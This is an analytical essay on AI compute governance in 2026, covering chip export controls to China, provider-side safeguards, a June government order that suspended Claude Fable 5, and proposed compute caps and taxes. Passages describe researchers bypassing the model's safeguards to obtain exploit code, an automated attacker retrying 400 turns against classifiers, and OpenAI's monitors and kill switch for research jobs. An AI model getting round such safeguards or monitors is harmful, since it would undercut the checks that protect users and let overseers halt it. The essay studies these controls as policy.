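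Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. That would be more than half of the AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The 600,000 figure seems inconsistent with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion buys only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Even if the true figure is much lower, it was the Chinese government that kept these chips out of use in autumn 2026.

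Several large internet companies each got about 10,000 H200s. At the rate vLLM measured for Kimi K3, three coding sessions per chip, each company's chips would support about 30,000 sessions at once.

### Remote use

Chinese companies could also rent time on other companies' chips abroad. This was mostly legal, even though BIS had required licences since November 2023 for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. BIS repeated that requirement on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but it let data centres keep using chips they already had "until further notice", which angered some members of Congress.

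BIS closed much of that route on 19 November, saying it aimed to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes two main changes (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the customer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop.

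The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or four Nvidia GB200 racks. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, four racks could run about 15,000 agents at once with 25,000-token prompts, or about 1,200 with 128,000-token prompts. Training a leading model takes far more chips, so the threshold rules out frontier training in one place but allows modest serving. The news site AIAIAI.FYI (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis therefore thinks Chinese labs may train at home and run inference overseas.

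BIS adds together sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them, and a large serving fleet normally does all three. To have small blocks of chips counted separately, a company serving many users would have to run each block as a separate service and accept that some would be idle while others had queues.

### Signs of strain at Chinese developers

DeepSeek stopped API customers from adding money to their accounts on 6 February 2025, citing limited server capacity, and let them start again on 25 February. Its R1 model had become famous worldwide a few weeks earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and within days "temporarily paused new subscriptions" (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Moonshot wrote that 48 hours of demand had brought it close to its capacity limits. Existing subscribers kept their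 access, and the company promised to reopen new subscriptions in batches.

These episodes are weaker evidence about export controls than they look. OpenAI and GitHub, which don't face the controls, have also closed sign-ups for weeks at a time, and any company whose product suddenly becomes popular can run out of chips. The controls matter more once a shortage has begun, because American companies can bid for Blackwell chips and Chinese companies mostly can't.

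In July 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek was serving its own models slowly and in very large batches, to save chips for research. Use of those models through other companies' servers had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's release, while DeepSeek's own share of the traffic fell, a loss it had apparently decided to accept.

The comparison with American developers is clearest on speed, though the evidence is informal. Shen writes that many users found Kimi K3 noticeably slower than the top US models. K3 is also very large, so some of the delay might remain on better hardware.

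Chinese prices don't reflect the chip shortage. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, though a company short of chips would normally be expected to charge more. Chinese developers that publish their weights can't easily do this, because another host can offer the same model for less. Their shortages lead instead to slow replies and closed sign-ups, and the low prices probably make the queues longer. Subscription quotas are harder to compare, since most providers don't state them in tokens.

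### How capacity leaks through

**Rented chips** abroad make up an estimated 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027, according to Institute for Progress figures cited by the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. About two-thirds of the overseas demand is in Southeast Asia. If the November rule ended all renting there and nothing replaced it, China would lose about 15% of its total computing power. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, and at most 63%, if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Chips freed up by the rule could go to American customers, which is one reason rents fell in late November. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to the SemiAnalysis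 article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

Smuggling may matter more. Nanos and his co-authors estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If they were all GB300s, that would be about 720,000 chips, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Older chips do less computation per watt, so the true total in H100-equivalents is probably lower, but it could still match all the computing power Chinese companies were thought to own at the end of 2025.

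The public evidence that AI servers reach China through other countries comes from trade statistics. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers. Their average value jumped in 2026. Memory prices also rose sharply that year, which made ordinary servers more expensive but is unlikely to have raised their price to $400,000.

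The article finds at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips, which would draw less than half a gigawatt. So the public data support less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on SemiAnalysis's private sources. It seems safe to conclude that smuggling is large, but the evidence is probably too weak for a precise estimate.

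**Domestic chips** are still weak. Garcia Herrero writes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55–75% below the H100, a 2022 chip. Their makers also compete with phone and car companies for the limited output of SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer. The performance gap is smaller for serving. Huawei designed the 950DT for decode and training, with a planned memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, the same as the H20's. It could be a respectable decode chip if Huawei can get enough high-bandwidth memory. BIS restricted exports of that memory in December 2024, which may affect Chinese serving more than the limits on processors do.

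Open weights let the computation happen entirely outside China. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, about a week after it closed sign-ups, and from then on any foreign company with enough chips could sell access to K3. A customer in Germany can then use a Chinese model without using a Chinese-owned chip, although Moonshot loses most of the revenue. Open weights help users inside China much less.

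### Deployment, quality and self-reliance

Lennart Heim argued in a 2025 commentary for RAND that the US advantage in computing power would show more in how widely each country could use the best models than in how good those models were. A country with few chips can still train a few excellent models, but it will run fewer agents, serve fewer customers and try fewer experiments. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, the 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned could run about 20 million agents with medium-length prompts if the chips did nothing else.

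Kimi K3 fits the argument well, because it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks and its maker ran short of capacity within days. But by October the best open-weight models were well behind the American leaders on broader tests, so quality may be suffering too. Garcia Herrero expects the November rule to reduce mainly China's training capacity. This is compatible with Heim's view, because the rule removes large blocks of the newest chips, which training needs, while the older limits reduced the total supply. Each developer then decides which work to give up, and if it moves chips from users to researchers, the loss of training chips will show up as a shortage of serving capacity.

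The main argument against the controls is that they push China to make its own chips and to design models that need fewer of them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the controls a failure on these grounds in May 2025, though his company had a financial interest in selling chips to China. The argument about efficient design is weaker than the one about chipmaking. DeepSeek's compressed cache saves a great deal of memory bandwidth, and a company with poor chips would naturally work hard on that. But DeepSeek published the method, so American developers can use it on a far larger fleet, and the ratio between the two countries' capacity stays the same.

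The effect on Chinese chip making is more serious. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips buy from Huawei or Cambricon instead, and chip makers improve by producing in volume. That improvement will take years, but the shortage is immediate. People who expect the next two or three years of AI to be decisive therefore tend to favour the controls, while those who expect a slower contest have more reason to worry about China becoming self-sufficient in chips.

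It is also unclear how much of China's effort to build its own chips was caused by the controls. Huawei was selling AI chips before 2022. When Washington later offered H200s, Beijing let in only a few, even though Chinese developers were turning customers away. A government willing to accept that shortage would probably have backed domestic chips without the controls, although three years of American bans and reversals must have made the choice easier.

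## Controls applied where models are served

Governments can limit who gets chips through export controls, and they can also regulate the services that run on those chips. Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse it, answer it with a weaker model or keep a copy of the request. A cloud company that only rents out chips knows who its customers are and how many chips they use, but usually not what they ask a model to do.

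### What providers can do

| Control | Trigger | What it stops | Cost in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Opening an account or asking for a restricted service | Anonymous and barred users | Almost none |
| Quota by risk | Repeated requests of a sensitive kind | Large operations, though not a single answer | None (it frees chips) |
| Approved-user programme | An organisation's application | Use by anyone the provider hasn't approved | Almost none |
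| Routing to a weaker model | Software flags the topic | The best model's help with that topic | Roughly neutral |
| Data retention | Every request | Nothing directly, but it exposes attacks spread over many requests | Storage only |
| Central halt | A decision by staff or a monitoring system | All further output from a job | Small, but the monitoring can take 20% |

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of routing. Small AI systems called classifiers screen its requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

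Opus 4.8 tokens cost half as much as Fable 5 tokens. If 5% of the load moved to a model that needs half the computation, total computation would fall by 2.5%, though running the classifiers would use some of that saving. Routing therefore requires few additional chips, if any.

The 5% average hides large differences between users. A biologist, for example, loses Fable 5 for most of the working day. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate the model, and that the fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, was 100%. The average also dates from launch, before Anthropic added a stricter classifier in late June that flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

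Approved-user programmes lift such limits for people the provider trusts. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers Fable 5 with its biology safeguards removed but its cybersecurity safeguards still on. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has three levels, according to a programmer's digest, ice-ice-bear (2026). Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders get fewer refusals, and authorised testers of security systems can use a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

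Identity checks are slow, so they work best before a customer starts using the service. They also cover only the provider's direct customers. When a company builds Claude into its own software, Anthropic knows the company but may not know who typed the prompt.

AI companies mostly based their 2026 quotas on load, but they could base quotas on risk instead. Distillation takes a vast number of questions, and breaking through safeguards usually takes many attempts. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns and started again whenever the classifiers blocked it. A daily cap on flagged requests would slow both, but it would not stop someone who needs a single answer and gets it on the first try.

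Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' clouds. It says it doesn't train on the data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. Storing the data is cheap. A token is about four bytes of English text, so a month of all the tokens that Exponential View counts worldwide would fill roughly 50 petabytes, which a large cloud company could easily afford to store. Retention costs Anthropic more in lost customers, since some won't send confidential material on these terms.

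### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects requests from all the jobs Control Room covers. This is safer than letting the jobs run, but one fault could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research.

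The system covers research but not customers. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised design and already have their own way to take a model down. It hasn't said how long that takes.

Detecting and reviewing a problem can take much longer than halting the activity. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent writing 35 tokens per second produces about 126,000 tokens in that hour and about 1,200 during a 35-second halt. OpenAI has since automated some of these decisions. It now stops a training job automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according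 to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The monitoring also uses the most computation. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger systems, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the figure reflects internal research. If customer traffic needed the same scrutiny, a full fleet would serve about 17% fewer tokens. With capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, a provider would make up that loss in about eight weeks, so it is bearable. But the provider would have to turn customers away during those weeks, and in a severe shortage it would be tempted to monitor less.

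### The order of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could get a leading model switched off within a day. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main cloud suppliers, reported this to the administration on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

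Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic did not comply. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The letter barred access by all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Export rules count anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident as foreign. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American security teams. Opus 4.8 and the older models stayed available.

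The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the episode as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It advises companies to search their sales tools, coding software and automated workflows for anything that uses the two models, including software that switches to the newest model automatically.

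Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that a narrow way round the safeguards should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, White House AI adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model and that "Dario refused".

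The technical evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. In the company's tests of other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask.

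Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to its letter, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so for a few days the version with fewer safeguards was the only one available. The government evidently trusted a short list of customers more than the classifiers. On 30 June it removed the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

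By then Anthropic had trained the stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. DW reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set conditions in his letter, including that Anthropic proactively detect and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models and "a significant compute allocation" for testing them. This adds to the demand for its chips, though Anthropic has not said by how much.

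### Whether using a model is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. BIS often uses these letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The letter's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by countries including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither establishes that using a model over the internet is an export.

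Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export only if the access "releases" the technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code.

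Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation can transfer some of a model's ability through answers in bulk. But the regulations exclude compiled software from the same rule, even though a skilled programmer can work back from it to something like the source code. Some individual answers may themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for making a restricted item, but the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot or API access at all.

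Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic complied throughout. Few companies that depend on government goodwill would refuse, so a power can be effective even when its legal basis is doubtful.

A firmer legal basis for such an order has since become harder to find. The Biden administration's diffusion framework had created an export category for model weights, but BIS formally abolished it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The replacement rule covers chips in data centres. A repeat of the June order would have to rely on the same kind of letter unless Congress passes a law.

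### Laws that reach serving

Most AI laws in force in late 2026 require developers to disclose information, but few let an official stop a model that is already serving customers.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Power over a model in service |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can restrict its access to the market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None directly |
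| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | A federal regulator could block it if dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | The same, and advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | The same blocking power, and developers would be liable for some harm |

The EU's law grants the strongest powers of the three already passed. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, limit its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power over a company's own laboratories is less certain, because some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers internal testing.

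The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the California and New York laws. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These duties affect serving indirectly, because a developer must follow any deployment rule it publishes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single framework for the Californian and European requirements. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

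The three federal proposals would all put a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would apply at release, so it would decide whether a model is served at all. The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest in development, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions that harm outsiders. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

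None of these laws or proposals specifies how a provider should divide its capacity among customers, which is a separate question from limiting total computation. After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The MONITOR Act comes closest to that position.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

A cloud company can check who its customers are without knowing which models they run. The US government first tried to require such checks on January 19, 2021, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. The order directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The concern at the time was hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets.

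President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have required both these reports and identity checks on foreign customers. Cloud companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The identity checks would have covered foreign customers who rented servers to run a model, while the reports covered only training. Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back.

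Export controls have since brought back customer checks. Chinese buyers of H200s must screen remote users, and the November rule requires a licence once a data centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its use after buying the chips. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review how they vet customers and consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate.

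The 2024 proposal would have required identifying every foreign customer. The November rule instead sets a quota based on risk and does not affect small customers. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has a TPP of 288,000, so a data centre could rent 41 of them to Chinese companies without exceeding the rule's threshold. Someone renting one server for a cyberattack would be far below it.

### Does scarcity make refusals stick?

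Refusing a customer matters only if the customer can't get the same thing elsewhere. The argument is that a refusal has more effect when chips are scarce, because other providers are full and rented servers are expensive.

Open-weight models are the main difficulty for this argument, because people can run them without a provider that could refuse requests or keep records. Epoch AI finds that they trail the best closed models by about four months. If that is right, a refusal delays a determined user by about four months, however strict the provider is.

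How far open-weight models lag varies greatly by task. Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on some benchmarks about five weeks after Fable 5's release, but open-weight models were still well behind on broader tests in October. There was no lag for the flaws in the Amazon report, since Kimi K2.7 could already find them. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 without its safeguards above any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so someone who can't get it has no equivalent, at least for a while.

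The other question is whether a refused user could get the chips to run an open-weight model. A server with eight B200s has enough memory for Kimi K2.6, and renting one cost about $1,700 a day at late November's rate of $9.07 per chip-hour. Quilici and colleagues ran 196 coding sessions on such a server with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that number, each session costs less than $9 a day, which a criminal group or even a keen amateur could afford. Someone who needs only a few sessions can instead buy tokens from a company that hosts the model.

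A shortage holds back large operations more. At the same ratio, 10,000 simultaneous sessions would need about 51 servers, or 408 chips, and cost roughly $89,000 a day. In the spring, when many providers couldn't fill even an order for 64 chips, an operation of that size would probably have had to wait, and a refusal by a leading provider would have delayed it significantly. By late November, spare servers were available even though rents were still well above their April level, so price is a poor guide to how much a shortage holds back an operation. A better test is whether a newcomer can get a few hundred chips within days, and that had become easier.

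Scarcity therefore makes refusals more effective mostly against users who need hundreds of chips or more, and mostly while open-weight models lag in the relevant skill. It adds little against one person who wants help with one exploit, which is the case Fable 5's classifiers exist to prevent. Those classifiers are still useful because they deny attackers the best model during the months when it is ahead and defenders are using it to fix their software, but they would be about as useful if inference capacity were plentiful.

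### Objections

Retention and identity checks create records that a government might want to see. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business customers that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now related. Some of Fable 5's independent testers withheld their private questions because they feared losing control of them. The case for retention is that a careful attacker splits a job into requests that look harmless individually, and only a stored history reveals the pattern. A provider can't store data only from suspicious accounts, because it doesn't know in advance which those are. Limiting who may read the data, and for what purpose, is a more promising compromise.

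Controls at the provider also concentrate power. Reddie argues that responsibility is moving from governments to AI companies, whose commercial interests don't always match the public's. The June order also gave the government power over providers. One person familiar with the episode told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". An official said that models at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration, and that rivals' models had not reached that level. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Published criteria would answer much of this objection, since the worst feature of the June order was that outsiders could not tell what standard Anthropic had failed.

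Unequal access is harder to fix, because approved-user programmes are unequal by design. When Fable 5 launched, AI researchers accused Anthropic of quietly limiting the model's help with their work. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Biologists at institutions too small to join a programme get the weaker model for most of their questions. A provider could reduce the harm by telling users about every limit and publishing how it chooses approved users.

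Foreign customers have the least recourse. They lost Fable 5 overnight on 12 June because of a dispute they had no part in, and a published list of criteria wouldn't stop that from happening again. A foreign company that depends on AI now has a good reason to keep an open-weight model running as a backup, and such orders will become less effective as more companies do this.

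## Caps, taxes and limits on building

Refusing a customer or switching off a model affects particular users. Other proposals would limit how much AI runs overall, by capping or taxing computation or by stopping the construction of data centres. The laws already in force mostly count only the computation used to train a model.

### What training thresholds miss

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as President Biden's revoked executive order did. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed European, American and British thresholds and found that none attached a duty to the computation used to run a model.

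Ord's example shows what this leaves out. A developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European line, and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference on each task. Ord estimates that it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷, a hundred times over the line. His earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), has a rule of thumb for this:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

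A 10,000-fold increase in inference is four orders of magnitude, so the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, close to Ord's 27.

If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, a boosted answer takes 10 million. Those tokens would cost about $120 at the price Apple's engineers could get for Kimi K2.6 output, and a GB200 rack serving medium-length prompts would take about 80 seconds to generate them. No provider could offer this to everyone, but a chip shortage wouldn't stop someone who cares about only a few hundred questions.

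Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the example against public test results. To score 70% on a science test, models needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times the computation needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a tenfold cut in training computation requires about 25 times the inference, though the two token counts differ by only 14 times. At these rates, 10,000 times the inference would replace a 700- to 3,000-fold increase in training computation, which supports Ord.

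In every period Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any token budget. That is a good reason to keep the thresholds, but the data have a limited range because they cover only single runs of each test. Someone using 10,000 times the usual inference would probably make thousands of attempts and keep the best, a method Ruiloba Portilla leaves for future work.

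Much smaller multiples of inference already matter. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, which is below the European training-compute threshold. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, report in *Position* that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

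### Repairing the thresholds

Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. This would cover his example but give up the simplicity that makes a threshold useful. Regulators could instead test what models can do with a large inference budget. Ord thinks the EU could switch to such a test under its existing law but that California could not. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference, so the European system covers it better than the threshold alone does.

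*The Inference Gap*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes three additions to that code:

- Developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model.
- They test for dangerous capabilities at that budget.
- They keep full reasoning traces for high-risk uses, which auditors can request.

Testing at the maximum setting would fix a fault, but for a model like Claude Opus 5.5 it could cost about ten times as much as testing at the lowest setting.

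The declaration is weaker because it covers a single call. Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent can make hundreds of calls on one task, and that their combined computation can far exceed the computation used in training. A developer could truthfully declare a modest budget per call while its agents used hundreds of times as much on each task. A declared budget per task would be harder to define but would include all of these calls. The reforms also do little about open-weight models, whose developers can only recommend a budget, or about small models distilled from larger ones.

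Goemans and colleagues propose that developers ask what a person with a given amount of money and time could get out of a model, rather than look for its absolute limit. They also discuss having cloud companies monitor for unusual surges in computation, but doubt that misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use. To the objection that regulators should concentrate on the underlying model because it still determines what extra inference can achieve, they answer that more people can do harm as the abilities available to everyone rise, even if the best systems stay the same. This justifies more testing, though not necessarily a legal limit on inference.

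All these repairs would change which models regulators examine and how thoroughly, but they would barely affect how many tokens a provider can serve. A rule that counted inference directly might have a larger effect, though Ord was wary of such a rule in an earlier essay. A training threshold identifies dangerous models, while a limit that includes inference depends on how people use them.

### Ceilings on operations per second

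Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to bar any AI system from computing faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. He would also cap the total computation behind any output, including training, at 10²⁷ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists only one other speed limit, Andrea Miotti's proposed 10¹⁹ operations per second.

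A GB200 rack can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ four-bit operations per second, so Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ equals about 139 racks, or 10,000 chips, and Miotti's equals 1,000 chips. The same hardware does half as many eight-bit operations per second and a quarter as many 16-bit ones, so Aguirre's cap could also mean 20,000 or 40,000 chips. A legal cap would therefore have to name the number format. Aguirre's conversion treats 10¹⁸ operations per second as roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 Blackwells, which makes one Blackwell equal to ten H100s, compared with about 2.5 by the usual measure.

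By Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, 139 racks could serve:

| Input per request (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Agents writing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 58 million | 1.7 million |
| 25,000 | 17 million | 500,000 |
| 128,000 | 1.4 million | 41,000 |

Including input tokens, the middle row comes to about 450 million tokens per second, or 9% of Exponential View's estimate for the whole world. That is a large service, but the leading companies run much larger ones. If OpenAI used half of its late-2025 fleet to serve users, that half was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 35 times the cap.

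Whether the cap would limit OpenAI depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre's definition counts every computation that could have affected an output. Different users' conversations on the same chips don't affect each other, so a provider could serve any number of them without reaching the cap. With medium-length prompts, about 500,000 agents would have to work together on one job to reach 10²⁰. But Aguirre also suggests using the total speed of the cluster running the model as a shortcut for estimating the rate. By that measure, a provider reaches the cap at 139 racks, even if its customers' conversations are unrelated.

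The narrow definition suits his aim of preventing a runaway to superintelligence. It would not restrict ordinary services, so the proposal is less of a cap on serving capacity than its headline number suggests. It would become such a cap if a regulator adopted the shortcut.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction, deliberately proposes few limits on inference. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval above 10²². Existing models could keep running, but nobody could hold more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. One server with eight B200s exceeds that limit, so nearly all commercial serving would take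 place under inspection, though the treaty would not cap the tokens served.

The treaty only works if countries stop in time. Scher and colleagues write that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, or one that can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference too, which "would require more invasive measures". The second kind of model may be close, since OpenAI's research teams were already running about three agent-workdays for each human workday in August 2026.

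### Taxing tokens or compute

A cap fixes the quantity of computation and lets the price vary, while a tax adds a fixed cost and lets the quantity vary. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. He wanted to share the gains from AI with people who lose out because of it, not to reduce its use, and a 3% tax would reduce use very little.

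Tokens are an awkward thing to tax, because their cost varies so much. Take two jobs that each cost a customer about ten cents on Claude Fable 5.2. One is a step in a long coding session, with 142,000 tokens of input, 96% of them cached, and 444 of output. The other is a question with 8,000 tokens of new input and a 1,000-token answer. The $1 rates below are invented for illustration:

| Tax | On the coding step | On the question |
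|---|---|---|
| 3% of the price | 0.3 cents | 0.3 cents |
| $1 per million tokens, input and output | 14 cents | 0.9 cents |
| $1 per million output tokens | 0.04 cents | 0.1 cents |

A flat tax on every token would more than double the price of the coding step and raise the price of the question by 9%, although the two cost the same. It would penalise caching, which saves computation. A tax on chip-hours avoids the problem by charging for the scarce resource itself. A 10% tax of this kind would have cost Anthropic about $890 million in the first half of 2026, including $240 million for the chip-hours used to serve customers.

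A tax on inference may not reduce use at all during a shortage. If a provider already has a queue, some customers pay more or the provider accepts a thinner margin, and the next customer in line takes any capacity that comes free. A tax would reduce use more in a glut, but not for long. The price of reaching a fixed test score falls 13-fold a year, which would offset a 50% tax in about two months. A government would have to keep raising the rate to hold use down.

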